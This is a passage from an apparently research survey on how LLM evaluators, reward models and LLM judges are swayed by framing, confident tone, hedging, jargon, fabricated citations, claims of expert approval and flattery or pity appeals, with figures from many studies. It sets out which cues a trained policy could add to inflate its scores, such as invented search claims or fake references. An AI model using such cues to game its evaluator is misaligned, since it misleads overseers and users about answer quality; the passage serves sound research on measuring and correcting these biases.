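| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | 0.193 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 4.16 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than if they had answered 0.5 every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low. When the researchers told models to assume a prior of 0.5, calibration improved a little but the ranking got worse. Stating the correct prior in the prompt therefore did not make models behave like the receiver in the theory, who knows the prior.

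The slope β measures whether individual updates are the right size. Igoe and colleagues showed each model the same questions with no summaries, then with one, two and so on up to 16, and recorded every change in the model's stated probability. They compared how often hypotheses were true after large updates with how often they were true after near-zero updates from similar starting beliefs. If a 5 dB update matches a 5 dB increase in the actual odds, β is 1. If the actual odds rise by only 2.5 dB, β is 0.5 and the model overreacts.

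Every model had a slope (β) below 1. Qwen3's slope was 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. If an evaluator with this slope moved from 0.3 to 0.56 in the dosage case, it should have moved only to 0.33. With the classifier's slope of 0.41, it should have moved only to 0.40. In both cases, the evaluator would accept an answer that it should reject.

The models that write out a probability give slightly different numbers each time, and this noise makes them look more prone to overreact than they are. The slopes also exclude updates in which the stated probability did not change. For the Ibis0 version with a slope of 0.89, that was 68 percent of all updates, so its good result describes only about a third of them.

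The noise cannot explain the classifier's result, because the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. It made the best forecasts of all the models but did poorly on two consistency tests. In the first, the researchers presented a supporting result, an artificial mirror image of it that refutes the hypothesis, and then both together. The weight of the pair should equal the sum of the two weights, but the classifier was off by 4.16 dB, a factor of 2.6 in the odds. In the second, a strong supporting result counted for 1 dB more when it came first than when it came later. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly consistent on both. An evaluator's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it treats any one statement in a justification.

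On average, every model updated in the right direction after supporting and refuting results, and updated little after inconclusive ones. The models were worse at judging relevance. Experts had ranked the types of evidence by how directly they bear on a hypothesis, and even the model that agreed most with this ranking had correlations with it of only 0.18 to 0.37. Claude Opus 5, for instance, gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across the genome. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the experts' ranking may partly explain the low correlations.

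The benefits of training also carried over only partly to new areas. When trained on two areas and tested on the third, the classifier kept 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The improvement in calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in each area were true.

The summaries in these tests are laboratory results in a fixed format and were not written to persuade, so they are easier for a model to weigh than a justification from a trained policy.

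### Whether models respond to reliability

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on evidence of varying quality. For each science question, a language model wrote pairs of passages that both contained the correct answer. In some pairs, one passage cited a reputable source and the other an anonymous post. In others, one described a controlled experiment and the other a casual observation, or the passages differed in detail or in how recent the findings were. The tested models stated higher confidence with the stronger passage, but their accuracy and calibration did not always improve.

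A Bayesian would also be more confident with better evidence, but the test does not establish whether the difference in confidence was the right size. It also does not distinguish reliable evidence from evidence that is only described as reliable. The test used the words "controlled experiment" when no experiment had taken place, and a policy can write the same words just as easily.

Kim and colleagues used school-level maths problems to test how models treat bad reasoning. Without help, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 8 percent of the problems, and its average stated confidence was 0.74. When given worked solutions whose sentences the researchers had replaced with conflicting ones, it solved only 2 percent, but its confidence rose to 0.93. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 24 to 17 percent, and its confidence fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.88.

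In another version, the worked solution was wrong but ended with the correct answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence rose to 0.99, almost as high as with a correct solution. GPT-4o's confidence fell to 0.83, even though its accuracy more than doubled. GPT-4o may have detected the faulty reasoning, while GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently responded simply to the presence of a solution.

### Text that carries no evidence

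Kim and colleagues also gave the models passages that belonged to a different question. A Bayesian would ignore such a passage, but the models' average confidence fell in five of the six combinations of model and question set. On the science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. Part of this drop was justified, because the passages also reduced the model's accuracy from 67 to 53 percent.

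Irrelevant text thus tends to lower confidence, but text that merely sounds relevant can help a sender. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage arguing for yes and one for no, asked for a one-word answer, and recorded which passage the answer agreed with. A passage's win-rate is the share of these comparisons in which the answer agrees with it, measured against at least five opposing passages, with each pair shown in both orders.

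They then edited passages and measured the change in win-rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with this control, adding a first line stating that the text was about the question raised the win-rate substantially. Adding scientific references, a more confident tone or more technical language either had no effect or lowered the win-rate. Among unedited passages, similarity to the question predicted success for every model except GPT-4, for which only 38 passages remained in the analysis.

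The line about the question has a weight of zero, because a passage can include it whichever answer is correct. The result on references is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues see it as a difference between models and people, who take references as a sign of credibility. But the references in the experiment came from a language model told to leave the content unchanged, so they were no evidence either, and the models were right to ignore them. This doesn't show that the models were sceptical, since they might have ignored genuine references too.

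Models also rated the credibility of single passages from 1 to 5, and these ratings had little to do with which passages won.

The newer studies qualify this picture but don't overturn it. Kim and colleagues found that descriptions of a source's quality affect a model's confidence in its own answer, but they didn't test which of two passages the model chooses. Igoe and colleagues showed that current models usually move in the right direction on real data, and measured by how much. Neither study repeated the 2024 edits, so a line that restates the question may still sway a current model. Results from comparing two web pages also don't establish how a citation affects a grade.

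### Framing as a shift outside Bayes' rule

The standard persuasion models have no place for an effect of wording alone. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, add one to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The sender first chooses a framing, such as a slogan, before it knows the facts of the case. The framing sets the receiver's starting belief, and the model takes this effect of words on belief as given. The sender then sends signals according to a rule, as before, and the receiver updates on them correctly:

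log-odds after = log-odds set by the framing + weight of the signal.

The sender uses the same framing whatever the truth is, so the framing provides no evidence about the case. In the dosage example, if a policy opened every answer with "In line with current clinical practice", that phrase would be framing.

In one of the paper's examples, a prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (The paper's description swaps guilt and innocence, but its figures fit this version.) The recommendation doubles the odds of guilt. If 33 percent of defendants are guilty and the judge knows this, his posterior after a recommendation to convict is 0.496, and he never convicts. If the prosecutor's choice of words raises the judge's starting belief to one third, a shift of less than 0.1 dB, the posterior reaches one half and he convicts two thirds of all defendants.

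The jump is this abrupt because the prosecutor's rule is fixed and happens to leave the judge right at his threshold. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the sender can choose the rule as well as the framing, its best payoff changes continuously with the starting belief. In the dosage case, where 30 percent of answers are right, suppose the framing sets the evaluator's starting belief to ν, between 0.3 and 0.5. The sender's best rule confirms all right answers and a share ν/(1 − ν) of the wrong ones, so that

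acceptance rate = 0.3 + 0.7 × ν/(1 − ν).

Without framing, the evaluator's starting belief ν is 0.3 and the acceptance rate is 60 percent. A framing effect of 1.9 dB raises ν to 0.4 and the rate to 77 percent. At 3.7 dB, ν is 0.5 and the evaluator accepts everything without any signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit of twice the prior therefore holds only for a receiver whose starting belief does not depend on wording.

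Dütting and colleagues searched for good framings by having GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the advertising text for a fictional clothing brand over many rounds. GPT-5.2 estimated what buyers would believe after reading each version. Both models improved on the original text, as measured by a score that combined the seller's calculated payoff with a rating of the text's accuracy. GPT-5.2's estimates were close to the judgements of 55 people, but the comparison covered only the original text.

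They argue that when the receiver is a language model, the sender can ask it for its belief, which makes the estimate "essentially exact". The credibility ratings in Wan and colleagues' experiment suggest otherwise, since what a model reports about a passage may differ from what drives its answer. A policy in training does not have this problem, because it receives the evaluator's actual score for every framing it tries.

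Recalibrating the evaluator's final score would not remove the incentive to use such phrases. If the correction keeps the scores in the same order, a phrase that raises a score still gives an advantage. Igoe and colleagues used a fitted formula to correct the probabilities from all their models. This lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 but left its ranking of the hypotheses almost unchanged.

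## Confident tone, hedging and jargon in reward models

Reward models learn how to score wording from comparisons between answers. Suppose pharmacists compare replies about drug doses for kidney patients and always choose the one with the right dose. In some pairs, one reply is plain ("Halve the dose") and the other is hedged ("I'm not certain, but it should probably be halved"). The pharmacists choose the plain reply in 70 percent of these pairs because it has the right dose more often. A reward model that can't tell which dose is right can still detect the hedge. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it then fits the choices best by scoring the plain reply log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher, even though the pharmacists ignored tone.

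If the reward model could identify the right dose, correctness would explain every choice and the hedge would get no weight. Tone therefore matters most on questions where the reward model is least able to identify the correct answer. Raters who choose the plain reply 70 percent of the time only because they dislike hedges would produce the same gap of 0.85 points, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

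### Certainty and hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how expressions of certainty and doubt affect the scores given by a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They asked for the capitals of countries and scored replies built on 30 phrases that language models often use. The mean score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for phrases of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain", and −1.86 for hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges means that a rater would choose the plain statement 99.7 percent of the time.

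The researchers then examined the comparisons used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the texts that raters chose and 5.02 percent of those they rejected. Phrases of certainty appeared in 2.72 percent of chosen texts and 2.95 percent of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than texts with phrases of certainty. The labels are therefore biased against hedges but not in favour of certainty.

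The reward model ranks the three kinds of wording in the same order as the labels, so the direction of its bias probably comes from the labels, but they don't account for its size. Even if "9 percent less often" means that raters split 54.5 to 45.5, that split corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18 points, about a thirtieth of the gap Zhou and colleagues measured. The test may explain part of the difference, because a hedge makes up much of a one-line reply about a capital city but very little of a long answer.

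A policy can also come to sound overconfident without any reward for claiming certainty, because dropping its hedges raises its score and makes it sound certain to users. In a trivia game with 25 participants, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements almost 90 percent of the time, about as often as on statements with a phrase of certainty. When a statement was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

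Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence expressed in numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line with a random confidence score to each answer. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, and a prompt explained the scale. They tested several models, including ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on comparisons, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores.

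When two copies of the same answer differed only in the number, these two models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had a high number and the better answer a low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without numbers. The numbers were random, so they gave no evidence about which answer was better. This result is compatible with the labels that Zhou and colleagues examined. Leng and colleagues compared high numbers with low ones but not with no number, so the result could be due entirely to the models giving lower scores to answers with low numbers.

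They proposed two corrections. The first trains the reward model further on answers with added numbers, so that a high number raises the score of an answer that raters chose and lowers the score of one they rejected. The second leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the policy's reward to

r = r̂ + 2 (r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ a running average of such scores, and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 and 0.6 respectively, so the policy does better to admit doubt about it.

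Across six question sets and two policies, both corrections brought stated confidence closer to accuracy than ordinary RLHF did, with similar or better accuracy. On school maths problems, the first correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 percentage points for Llama 3 8B. However, the first correction relies on raters' choices and the second on the reward model's scores, so neither checks whether an answer is correct. If an answer with a wrong dose scores above average, the second correction gives the policy extra reward for stating it confidently.

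Newer reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers in maths, reasoning and general knowledge. All five models gave wrong answers lower scores when the hedge was added. When only the right answer had the hedge, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

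### Jargon, vagueness and other features

The most detailed comparison with human preferences is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which covers five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. For the question about the benefits of exercise, GPT-4o wrote that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the jargon version and that it helps maintain healthy blood pressure in the plain one.

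Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, three of the researchers were the judges, because the questions required knowledge of language technology. They knew what the study was testing, which makes this comparison less independent than the others.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward models and the human majority each chose the version with more of the feature, and the percentage in which they disagreed. The last column gives the change in disagreement after the retraining described below, in percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The figure for length follows from the reported average disagreement of 39.4 percent.

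| Feature | Reward models | People | Disagreement | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5 | about the same | 12.6 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50 | 40.6 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Length | 60.1 | 33.7 | below 44 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 | above 50 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | about 61 | much lower | above 50 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

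The reward models chose the version with jargon slightly less than half the time, but more than twice as often as people did, and largely in different pairs. The models and people disagreed on more than 50 percent of pairs, whereas they would have disagreed on 49 percent if they had chosen independently at these rates. The models' choices about jargon therefore contained practically no information about which version people would prefer.

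Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also disagreed with people, most on length and vagueness. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 percent. The judges had to pick the better response without being given any criteria.

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. Yet in the controlled pairs, people chose the jargon version only 20.9 percent of the time. This is probably because jargon in ordinary comparisons often accompanies qualities that raters value, such as expertise or detail, while in the controlled pairs it appears without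 them. A reward model could therefore learn to reward jargon even if the raters in its training data did not like it.

Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small patterns in their training data. Correlations and preference rates can't fully establish this, because they reflect only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned its raters' 54.4 percent preference for jargon exactly would score an answer with more jargon only 0.18 points higher than an otherwise identical one. It would still choose that answer every time, while the raters would choose it only slightly more than half the time.

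A small lead can still have a large effect in training. With the penalty weight β = 0.1 from the citation example, a lead of 0.18 points multiplies by about six the odds that the policy uses jargon.

### Retraining on altered pairs

The proposed remedy starts from training pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o adds the feature to the rejected answer. The reward model then trains on the new pair, with the original chosen answer still marked as better. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, plus another 250 ordinary comparisons for structure and jargon.

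This reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and left scores on RewardBench almost unchanged. The improvement is statistically clear only for jargon and vagueness (see table). Another version combined examples for length, jargon and vagueness. It reduced the reward models' preference for jargon from 47.5 to about 23 percent, close to the human rate, and their preference for vagueness from about 61 to 38.5 percent.

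For structure and sycophancy, disagreement appears to have risen slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not chosen answers with these features more often than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature appears only in rejected answers, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. To teach the model to ignore it, developers would also need pairs in which the better answer has the feature.

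### Searching for unknown biases

These studies could find only the features that the researchers had thought of testing. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose the features. One model reads answers with their scores and suggests what the high-scoring ones have in common. Other models rewrite answers with and without each feature, and the most promising suggestions go through further rounds of variation. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but makes an LLM judge less likely to prefer the answer. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for people.

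The search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed a strict test on new questions. Surprisingly, the reward model often gives a higher score to text with triple spaces between the words. The candidates also included the technical vocabulary of cognitive psychology and, on questions about invented events, a false claim to have performed a search.

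The last of these resembles "I have checked the guideline" in the running case. In a follow-up test, the researchers added invented details to answers about made-up events. This raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93 percent chance that a rater would choose the version with the invented details. The LLM judge chose that version only 15.6 percent of the time.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer higher than another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it cited to the lower-scoring answer and removing that feature from the higher-scoring one. In the best configuration, 48 percent of explanations passed both tests, which means many plausible ones were wrong.

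For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method suggested six features that might raise scores without improving the answer. They include "polished prestige style", more decisive wording, and "credibility through quantified uncertainty", such as adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast of around 70 percent accuracy. Reward models may therefore penalise "I'm not sure" but still reward doubt that sounds precise, even if the policy's numbers have no basis.

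He and colleagues then retrained three reward models on pairs with these features added to the rejected answer. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to misleading answers, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on the discovered features. In the benchmark's style category, the targeted data did no better than ordinary data for any of the three models.

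### Three origins of a bias

These results suggest three ways a reward model can acquire a bias. The first is to inherit a preference its raters really had. The best example is the preference for structured answers, because people shared it even when the answers were otherwise the same. A reward model that reproduces this preference has learned what it was trained to learn, so any fault lies in using those raters' preferences as the standard.

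A reward model can also amplify a weak pattern in the labels. The OpenAssistant model's large penalty for hedges fits this description, although the short test replies may exaggerate the penalty. The reward for jargon seems to come both from amplification and from wrongly treating jargon as a sign of the qualities that usually accompany it.

A reward model may also have a bias that is absent from its preference labels. Raters seem unlikely to prefer triple spaces, for example, though nobody has shown that the Skywork comparisons contain no such pattern. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the comparisons fixed and change the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different values, even with the same source and amount of preference data.

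How a reward model responds to stated confidence may also depend on the language model it is built on. Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the same Skywork-V2 training process, each built on a different language model. They scored each answer with "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" added, and measured whether a model favoured "high" mainly on questions that it answered correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Llama 8B, 0.18 for Qwen 8B and 0.07 for the much smaller Qwen 0.6B. Cleaning the labels would not remove such differences.

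### When confidence is useful evidence

A confident tone can be evidence that an answer is right. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express their certainty. Answers with phrases of certainty were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for hedged answers. The odds of being right were therefore 2.4 times as high for the confident answers, a difference of 3.8 dB. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

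Suppose an evaluator that knows nothing about the subject has to choose between a confident answer and a hedged one from this population. If exactly one is right, and the two answers are independent, the confident one is right 71 percent of the time. An evaluator that ignored tone would choose correctly only half the time. This evidence justifies a score gap of log 2.4 = 0.87 points. The OpenAssistant model's gap between phrases of certainty and hedges was 2.68 points, about three times as large, though on different questions.

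How informative tone is also depends on the writer. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had language models assess whether political statements were true and explain their verdicts. The assertiveness of an explanation was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, which they estimated separately, and models with low certainty still wrote very assertively. An evaluator would lose little by ignoring tone in models like these, or in a policy that had learned to drop its hedges whether or not its answers were right.

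An evaluator that knows the subject needs tone less as evidence, but it can still use tone to reward honesty about doubt. Fein and colleagues propose that it should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer. If the evaluator ignored tone, it would score the two wrong answers equally, and the policy would have no reason to hedge when unsure.

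Their attempt to remove the bias shows that a correction can easily destroy useful information. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to stated confidence and subtracted it. For the model built on Qwen 8B, removing it completely raised the correlation between favouring "high" and being right from 0.18 to 0.39. For the one built on Llama 8B, removing it completely lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left the correlation at 0.35.

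## Citations, credentials and appeals to authority

A justification can also refer to something outside the text. The reply about the kidney patient's dose might cite a guideline, state that a kidney specialist has approved the dose, or carry a label attributing it to a pharmacist. An evaluator with enough time and access could check each of these claims, unlike a confident tone. But most evaluators read only the text, and a policy can easily write such claims whether or not they are true.

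### What the cues are worth when an evaluator can check them

A verified citation can be strong evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a published source supports the dose given in 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. An evaluator that opens the cited guideline and finds the dose there can raise its probability that the answer is right from 0.3 to 0.89. The evaluator has to check both that the guideline exists and that it contains the dose, because a real guideline that doesn't mention the dose supports the answer no better than an invented one.

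The value of an expert's approval depends on how well the expert catches mistakes. If a specialist approves 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, a confirmed approval raises the evaluator's belief that the answer is right to 0.66. The evaluator also needs to know how many specialists the sender asked. If the sender asks three who err independently and mentions only one who approved, the sender can get an approval for 99.9 percent of right answers and 49 percent of wrong ones. The belief then rises only to 0.47, and the evaluator should reject the answer even though the approval is genuine.

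A label naming the author is evidence about that author's answers in general. If pharmacists answer 80 percent of such questions correctly, confirming that the author is a pharmacist raises the probability that an answer is correct from the prior of 0.3 to 0.8. This helps an evaluator choose between answers by different authors, but not during training, when the same policy writes every answer and a true label would be the same on all of them.

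### Two opposite results on references

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether fake references change the verdicts of six LLM judges. They took 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets and had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person to support an answer. They then compared each judge's choices with and without the fake references.

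The judges' output varied a little from run to run, so Ye and colleagues also had them compare unchanged pairs twice. In further tests, they either told the judges which language models had written the answers or added a remark to the judges' instructions. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Change to the comparison | Changed verdicts, average of six judges (%) | Range across judges (%) |
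|---|---|---|
| None, simple repetition | 10.2 | 7.5–14.4 |
| Names of the models that wrote the answers | 13.8 | 12.3–16.5 |
| Remark about the author's identity, such as being a refugee | 18.7 | 8.6–32.1 |
| Fake reference in an answer | 21.1 | 13.5–33.8 |
| Irrelevant remark, such as the author's taste in food | 21.5 | 12.2–28.7 |
| Remark that most people prefer one answer | 31.2 | 20.9–39.0 |

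Fake references roughly doubled the number of changed verdicts. The share rose from 9.4 to 33.8 percent for ChatGPT but only from 14.4 to 15.4 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, a difference that could easily be chance with 150 pairs. Web addresses changed fewer verdicts than books and quotations did.

The irrelevant remark changed about as many verdicts as the fake references. The comparison is inexact because the remark appeared in the judge's instructions rather than in the answer, and its test used more pairs. Still, it shows that a judge can change this many verdicts without deferring to any authority.

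The measure also counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't establish that references help an answer. Some other evidence suggests that they do. In Ye and colleagues' illustrated example, the fake reference is added to the weaker answer. If they did this throughout, most changes probably favoured the answer with the reference. In their case studies, judges also gave citations as a reason for preferring an answer.

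Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Style Outweighs Substance* when they tried to raise a model's score with references. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge, in this case GPT-4o-mini, compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline model.

In the first version, they collected genuine references on 11 broad topics and added the list for the matching topic to the end of each answer. In the second, they gathered five to seven references related to GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text in academic format. The model's score fell by 49 percent in the first version and 48 percent in the second. The judge often called the references "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for the lower mark.

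Feuer and colleagues describe this as robustness to authority bias. The added references didn't raise the score, but a robust judge would have left it roughly unchanged. In a separate test with the same judge, changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by only 13 percent. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have penalized superfluous references much more heavily than factual errors. A general bias against long answers probably doesn't explain this, since shortening the answers as far as possible lowered the score by 63 percent.

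Several differences between the two experiments could account for the results:

- **References.** Ye and colleagues had each reference invented to fit the answer it supported. Feuer and colleagues added whole lists, which matched only the general topic or another model's answer.
- **Tasks.** Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in their pairs were close in quality, which makes a verdict easier to tip. Many Arena-Hard-Auto questions are about programming and other technical work, where a bibliography looks out of place.
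- **Judges.** GPT-4o-mini was not among Ye and colleagues' six judges, and those six already differed widely from one another.

Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The results may not conflict, because a judge that penalised references would also change its verdicts and so count as unstable in Ye and colleagues' measure. Together, the results suggest that judges react strongly to references they have not checked, and that a policy could gain or lose by adding them.

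### Changed verdicts and steered verdicts

To find out whether a cue persuades a judge, researchers need to know which way the judge's verdicts changed and how many would have changed without the cue. GPT-4o changed 21 percent of its verdicts when Ye and colleagues added a fake reference to an answer, and 7.5 percent when they simply repeated the question. In 100 verdicts, a 21 percent change could give the answer with the reference a net gain of 15, if 18 verdicts moved towards it and 3 away, or a net gain of one, if 11 moved towards it and 10 away.

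The problem is greater when someone argues with a judge after its verdict, because the request to think again can itself cause a reversal. Judges are most likely to reverse verdicts they were unsure about, whatever the challenger says. The right comparison is therefore with a neutral request to reconsider, with no argument for either answer.

A June 2026 study compared such challenges with neutral reconsideration. Many verdicts reversed, but the challenges did not shift verdicts towards the challenger, on net, any more than neutral reconsideration did. Without this control, the reversals would have looked like successful persuasion. They still show that the judges were unreliable, but a policy can't exploit an evaluator that reverses its verdicts equally often in both directions.

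### Citations attached to true and false claims

Another way to separate deference from other reactions is to vary the truth of the claim independently of its citation. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) does this with AuthorityBench, a benchmark of about 110,000 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half of the claims are true and half of the citations are fabricated, and the benchmark includes every combination of the two. Each claim also appears without a citation.

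Seven models responded to the claims. An eighth, Qwen3-8B, had the correct label for each claim and information about the source, and it marked each response as a hallucination or not. The benchmark therefore measures errors in what models write about a claim, not how they would grade an answer that contains it.

Fabricated citations raised error rates on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The rate rose from 17.6 to 37.3 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 32.1 to 47.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 13.0 to 16.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Khurana and colleagues interpret these errors as models denying correct facts.

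When a fabricated citation was included, error rates on false claims fell by between 6.5 and 13.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They rose by up to 4.6 points for Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models, and hardly changed for DeepSeek V3.2.

The three models that improved on false claims also had the largest increases in errors on true ones. If the errors on true claims are mostly denials, a fabricated citation made these models more likely to reject any claim it accompanied, which is the opposite of deferring to authority. The headline figures also overstate the overall loss of accuracy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, errors rose by 15 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones, an average increase of about 4 points.

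Some of this suspicion may be reasonable. If writers invent sources more often for false claims than for true ones, a citation that looks invented is evidence against the claim. But real citations raised GPT-5.4 mini's errors on true claims by 15.6 points, almost as much as fabricated ones did (19.6 points).

Half of all citations in this benchmark came from a different field than the claim, so a real citation isn't necessarily relevant. Khurana and colleagues had no suitable records for general knowledge, so they borrowed authors, journals and years from the other three fields. A genuine medical paper cited for a fact about a film may look as suspicious as an invented one. Error rates were also highest for general knowledge, where Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B both made errors on more than 77 percent of true claims with fabricated citations. The effect on legal claims was small and often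 not statistically significant.

Khurana and colleagues also state that every model had its highest error rate on true claims with fabricated citations. According to their own tables, this is not true of Gemma 3 4B, whose error rate was 24.1 percent on those claims and 42.2 percent on false claims with no citation.

In AuthorityBench, the journal's prestige and the national origin of the author's surname made practically no difference. Reputable sources did raise models' confidence in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the passages in that experiment made the quality of the source obvious, whereas a model in AuthorityBench would have to recognise prestige from the journal's name alone. If evaluators react in the same way, a policy would gain practically nothing by replacing an obscure journal with a famous one, and whether it gained anything by inventing a citation would depend on the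 evaluating model.

### Claims that an expert approves

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a statement of expert approval alongside six other kinds of persuasion. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes in the calculation, logic or notation. They added persuasive text to these solutions and asked 14 LLM judges to score them for correctness from 0 to 5. Since every solution was wrong, the added text could not be evidence that any of them was correct.

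The table covers GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, the four judges whose scores appear in full in the paper's main text. Each judge was scored on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | What the added text claims | Cases in which the score rose | Average change in those cases (%) | Average change in all 24 cases (%) | Average change for GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
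| Consistency | The judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | +3.55 | +3.2 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | The author's effort deserves something in return | 23 | +2.34 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Identity | The solution fits the judge's own values | 20 | +2.33 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Authority | An expert has approved the solution | 18 | +2.49 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | The judge is especially competent | 16 | +1.21 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
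| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.41 | −0.7 | −4.5 |
| Pity | The author worked under difficult conditions | 7 | +0.89 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Hwang and colleagues report how often each technique raised the score, and the average gain when it did. They count any rise as a success, however small, so a technique with no effect would succeed in about half the cases by chance. The average gain also leaves out cases where the score fell, which makes every technique look effective. Averaged over all 24 cases, the claim of majority support and the appeal to pity lowered scores.

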